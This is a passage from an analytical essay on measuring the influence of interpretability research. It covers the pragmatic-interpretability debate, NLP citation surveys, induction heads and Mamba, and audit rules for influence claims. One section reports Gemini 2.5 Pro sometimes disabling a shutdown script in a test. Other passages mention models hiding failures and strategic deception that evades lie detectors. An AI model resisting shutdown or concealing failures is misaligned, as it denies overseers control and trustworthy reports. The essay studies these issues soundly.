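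Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and judged progress by how accurately the SAEs reconstructed activations using few features. They now see this as a mistake and think they would have learned much more by trying SAEs on tasks. For example, they had predicted that probes built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false.

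They now recommend tying each project to a "proxy task", a test on today's models that tracks progress towards a larger goal. One example is predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to see within about two weeks whether a research direction is working. Nanda says in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that even true insights are not necessarily useful.

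The best reply on Bau's side is that judging research by tasks rewards progress only on problems someone has already recognised. A commenter on the pragmatic post asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected work may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and they want part of the field to keep doing it. But they think there is too much of it now, because researchers enjoy it most. They also define tasks broadly enough that a successful prediction about a model can count. Galileo could arguably have met that standard by predicting where Jupiter's moons would be the next night.

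The pragmatists' leading example also gives Bau some support. They open with the steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. But by their own account, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic usually follows its curiosity until it understands a behaviour, and finds tasks useful mainly as a final check. They treat the team as an exception that most researchers shouldn't copy. (Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved closer to the pragmatic position, with its December 2026 decision to favour safety work that can pay off within 18 months.)

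Both sides are arguing about which research to start, before anyone knows how it will turn out. Influence is easier to judge because the judging is done afterwards. No one in 1608 could have predicted what Galileo would see, but anyone can now follow the path from the Dutch spyglass to his lenses and then to his book about Jupiter's moons. So we should fund curious people because research is unpredictable, but that unpredictability isn't a good excuse for failing to show what their work later changed.

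### Skills that researchers carry with them

Influence through training is harder to trace. Nanda and colleagues describe an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was solving maths problems in a computer terminal after being told it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

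This result didn't require looking at activations, so it isn't an interpretability finding. But interpretability researchers produced it, and they think their habits of forming and testing hypotheses transfer well to such problems. That is plausible, though they admit these habits aren't unique to their field. A company could test the idea by giving the same puzzling behaviours to investigators with and without an interpretability background. Without such a comparison, the case shows that the researchers did useful work, but not that studying model internals made them better at it.

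### What citations and surveys can measure

The largest attempt to measure indirect influence comes from natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) built a graph of 185,384 papers, made up of the papers from two leading NLP conferences between 2018 and 2023 and the papers that cited them or that they cited. It also surveyed 138 people in the field.

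Most citations to interpretability and analysis papers came from outside that subfield, but other papers usually cited the influential ones as background. Mosbach and colleagues looked more closely at 456 papers that the search engine Semantic Scholar had marked as "highly influenced" by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. More than a third of those from outside the subfield proposed new methods. Of the 50 most-cited papers outside it, 22 were "highly influenced" by some interpretability work. They conclude that interpretability probably did not drive the leading work. That seems a little harsh when 22 out of 50 carry the label, but the label doesn't show that any of those papers would have been different without the work they cited.

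Orgad and colleagues summarise the same study as showing that the influence of interpretability research is mostly conceptual and that most citations don't credit it with any change to training, architecture or evaluation. This is more pessimistic than the original, which presents the new methods as counterexamples to the claim that such research doesn't improve models. The difference is surprising, since Marius Mosbach and Mor Geva co-wrote both papers.

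Neither summary provides much information about findings from activations. Mosbach and colleagues include any work that aims at a deeper understanding of how language systems behave or work internally. One of their examples of influence is a group of bias-reduction methods that cite datasets of stereotypes, which researchers can use without looking inside a model.

The survey is better evidence that ideas spread. Among respondents who worked on other subjects, 60% said interpretability and analysis research had given them ideas, and 65% said it had changed their picture of what models can and can't do. Most respondents thought progress would have been slower without it, but not impossible. Those who worked on it rated its effect on progress lower than the others did. Of the five areas in the survey, respondents rated the research least important for engineering large language models, and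 31% said it wasn't important there.

The survey reached very few people who make decisions at developers. PhD students made up 41% of respondents, and only one respondent was an industry practitioner who didn't do research. Some respondents rejected the question of usefulness altogether. One wrote, "It's cool! That's enough for me," which is roughly Bau's position.

Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. If each paper had three reviewers who judged independently, this would happen even if each of them flagged only about 8% of papers. But reviewers who didn't mention the problem may not have been looking for it. The share may well be higher elsewhere, since people who submit to a workshop on actionable interpretability have presumably tried to make their work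 actionable. The figure also reflects only reviewers' opinions of the papers, so it doesn't show whether anyone acted on the other 78.2%.

### From induction heads to Mamba

As a specific example of indirect influence, Orgad and colleagues also write that induction heads directly influenced the design of Mamba, a language-model architecture from 2023. This claim is unusually easy to check because the people involved published papers as they worked.

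An induction head is part of a transformer, the standard kind of language model. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came next. If "Harry Potter has already appeared in a text, the head helps the model predict "Potter" after the next "Harry". Olsson and colleagues studied these heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) as an explanation of how models learn from their prompts. They did so partly for safety reasons, since this kind of learning makes it harder to anticipate what a model will do after a long text.

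Fu, Dao and colleagues cited that work in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (December 2022), which tried to improve state space models. These models compress all earlier input into a state of fixed size, so long texts take less computation to process, but they were worse than transformers at language. The researchers used two small tests. In the induction test, a model had to output the token that had followed a special marker. In associative recall, it had to output the value paired with a given key.

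Two existing state space models scored 35.6% and 6.8% on the induction test, while a transformer scored 100%. The researchers inferred that the state space models lacked the ability to remember what followed a particular event and to compare tokens across a text. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both. It scored 100% on the induction test and nearly matched a transformer on ordinary text, with a perplexity of 21.0 against 20.6, compared with 24.9 for one of the older models (perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better). In the blog post *H3*, published the next month, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2023) again said that such tests had guided their work.

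Tri Dao then worked on Mamba with Albert Gu. Its main new idea is selection, which lets the model adjust how much it keeps in its state based on the current token. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) write that they built on "intuition" from tests such as induction heads and selective copying, in which a model has to copy some tokens and ignore others. This acknowledgment from the designers is much better evidence of influence than a claim by the people who discovered induction heads.

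But the rest of the paper makes the link look weaker. In its simplest form, the selection mechanism is:

gₜ = σ(Linear(xₜ))

hₜ = (1 − gₜ)hₜ₋₁ + gₜxₜ

Here xₜ is the current input, hₜ is the state, and gₜ is a gate between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the input. When the gate is near 0, the state stays the same and the input has no effect, while a gate near 1 replaces the state with the new input. Recurrent neural networks, an older family of models, already used gates like this, and Gu and Dao attribute their specific choices to that connection.

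The tests did affect one detail. A model has to ignore some tokens completely to pass them, so Gu and Dao first computed a single number from each token to adjust the gates in all channels of the state. They then found that using 64 numbers lowered perplexity on ordinary text from 8.97 to 8.71.

The dates also fit the claim poorly. According to Gu and Dao, a 2020 paper they had both worked on tried a special case of selection, before anyone had described induction heads in language models. Slow computation had held the idea back until they developed an algorithm that makes better use of a graphics chip's fastest memory. Selective copying, which adapts an older memory test, would also have shown the need for selection without interpretability. A basic state space model scored 18.3% on it, and adding selection raised the score to 97.0%.

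"Directly influencing the design" describes H3 better than Mamba's selection mechanism. For Mamba, the evidence reaches grade 3 on the scale used for language switching, since the designers name a design choice and something that inspired it. But they could plausibly have made the same choice without induction heads. Interpretability mainly gave the architects a test that anyone can run without looking inside a model. This is the kind of indirect influence the objection describes, and dated sources document it.

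This example also shows why a claim of influence needs to name the goal. Research with a partly safety-related motive contributed to a faster architecture. Orgad and colleagues count better performance as a legitimate result, but note that some researchers see it as a dual-use problem. A funder who cares only about safety might give this example no credit.

### When the evidence is confidential

Developers sometimes have good reasons to hide what a finding changed. Explaining how a probe altered a safeguard could help attackers bypass it, and describing a fault in the training data could reveal what the data contains. If there is no public record of a finding's influence, the right entry is therefore "unknown" rather than "none".

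An outside reviewer can read the internal notes under a confidentiality agreement and publish a short statement confirming the dates and the change of plan. METR already does something similar when it tells readers whether the redacted parts of a risk report mattered to its conclusions. Such a review takes a lot of expert time, and readers have to trust a reviewer whom the developer may have chosen.

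As an easier option, the developer can publish a cryptographic hash of its record on the day of the decision. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice nobody can alter the file without changing the string. When the record is no longer sensitive, the developer can release it, and anyone can confirm that it existed on that date. But the hash doesn't show that the record was honest or complete. A developer could also file hundreds of records and later release only the flattering ones, so it should number them and say how many there are.

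### When developers know what readers look for

Once readers start using a known list of checks, developers can write to satisfy it. The easiest way is to add "interpretability findings informed our decision" to a system card and change nothing else. A reader who gives credit for the word "informed" makes much the same mistake that Nanda and colleagues warn about with proxy tasks. In their example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

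The best remedy is for staff to write down, before the analysis, what they will do if they learn nothing new from it. Anyone who later claims that the analysis had influence then has to identify a departure from that plan. For the invented company with the false backup reports, the note might be one line: "Release on Thursday with the current weights."

This rule has drawbacks. Staff would have to write plans for many analyses that produce nothing useful, and exploratory work would fit the form badly. A team could also record a reckless plan it never intended to follow, so that ordinary caution would look like a response to the finding. Other teams might make trivial changes just to have something to report. A clean result would look useless, even if a bad one would have stopped the release.

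Random audits would make empty claims riskier. Suppose a developer makes 20 claims of influence in a year, and five are not backed by any actual change. An auditor who checks four claims at random has about a 72% chance of finding at least one of those five. The auditor would need the same access to internal records as a confidential reviewer, so one person could do both jobs. However, the developer would have to give up control over which claims are examined.

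### A rule for claims of indirect influence

Anyone who claims that a finding had indirect influence should name the intermediate step, date it, and find the person or document that took it up.

Suppose the invented company writes that its work on the "deception" feature has "strengthened our approach to testing". That sentence fails the rule because almost any work could be described this way. The company could instead write that the feature led a test engineer to suspect that the model hides failures when a tool returns nothing, that she added 30 tests of silent tool failures on 2 April, and that her note on the change cites the finding. An auditor could check every part of this account, and it would be good evidence even if the new tests had not yet affected a release.

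Longer paths need more caution. If a claim depends on three links and each has a 70% chance of being real, the whole path has about a 34% chance of being real, assuming the links are independent. Passing the rule shows only that someone used the finding. They might have reached the same result without it, so the auditor should ask the engineer what she would have tested otherwise. If the company can't name her or find her note, it can still say that its staff believe the research helped, as long as it presents this as their opinion.
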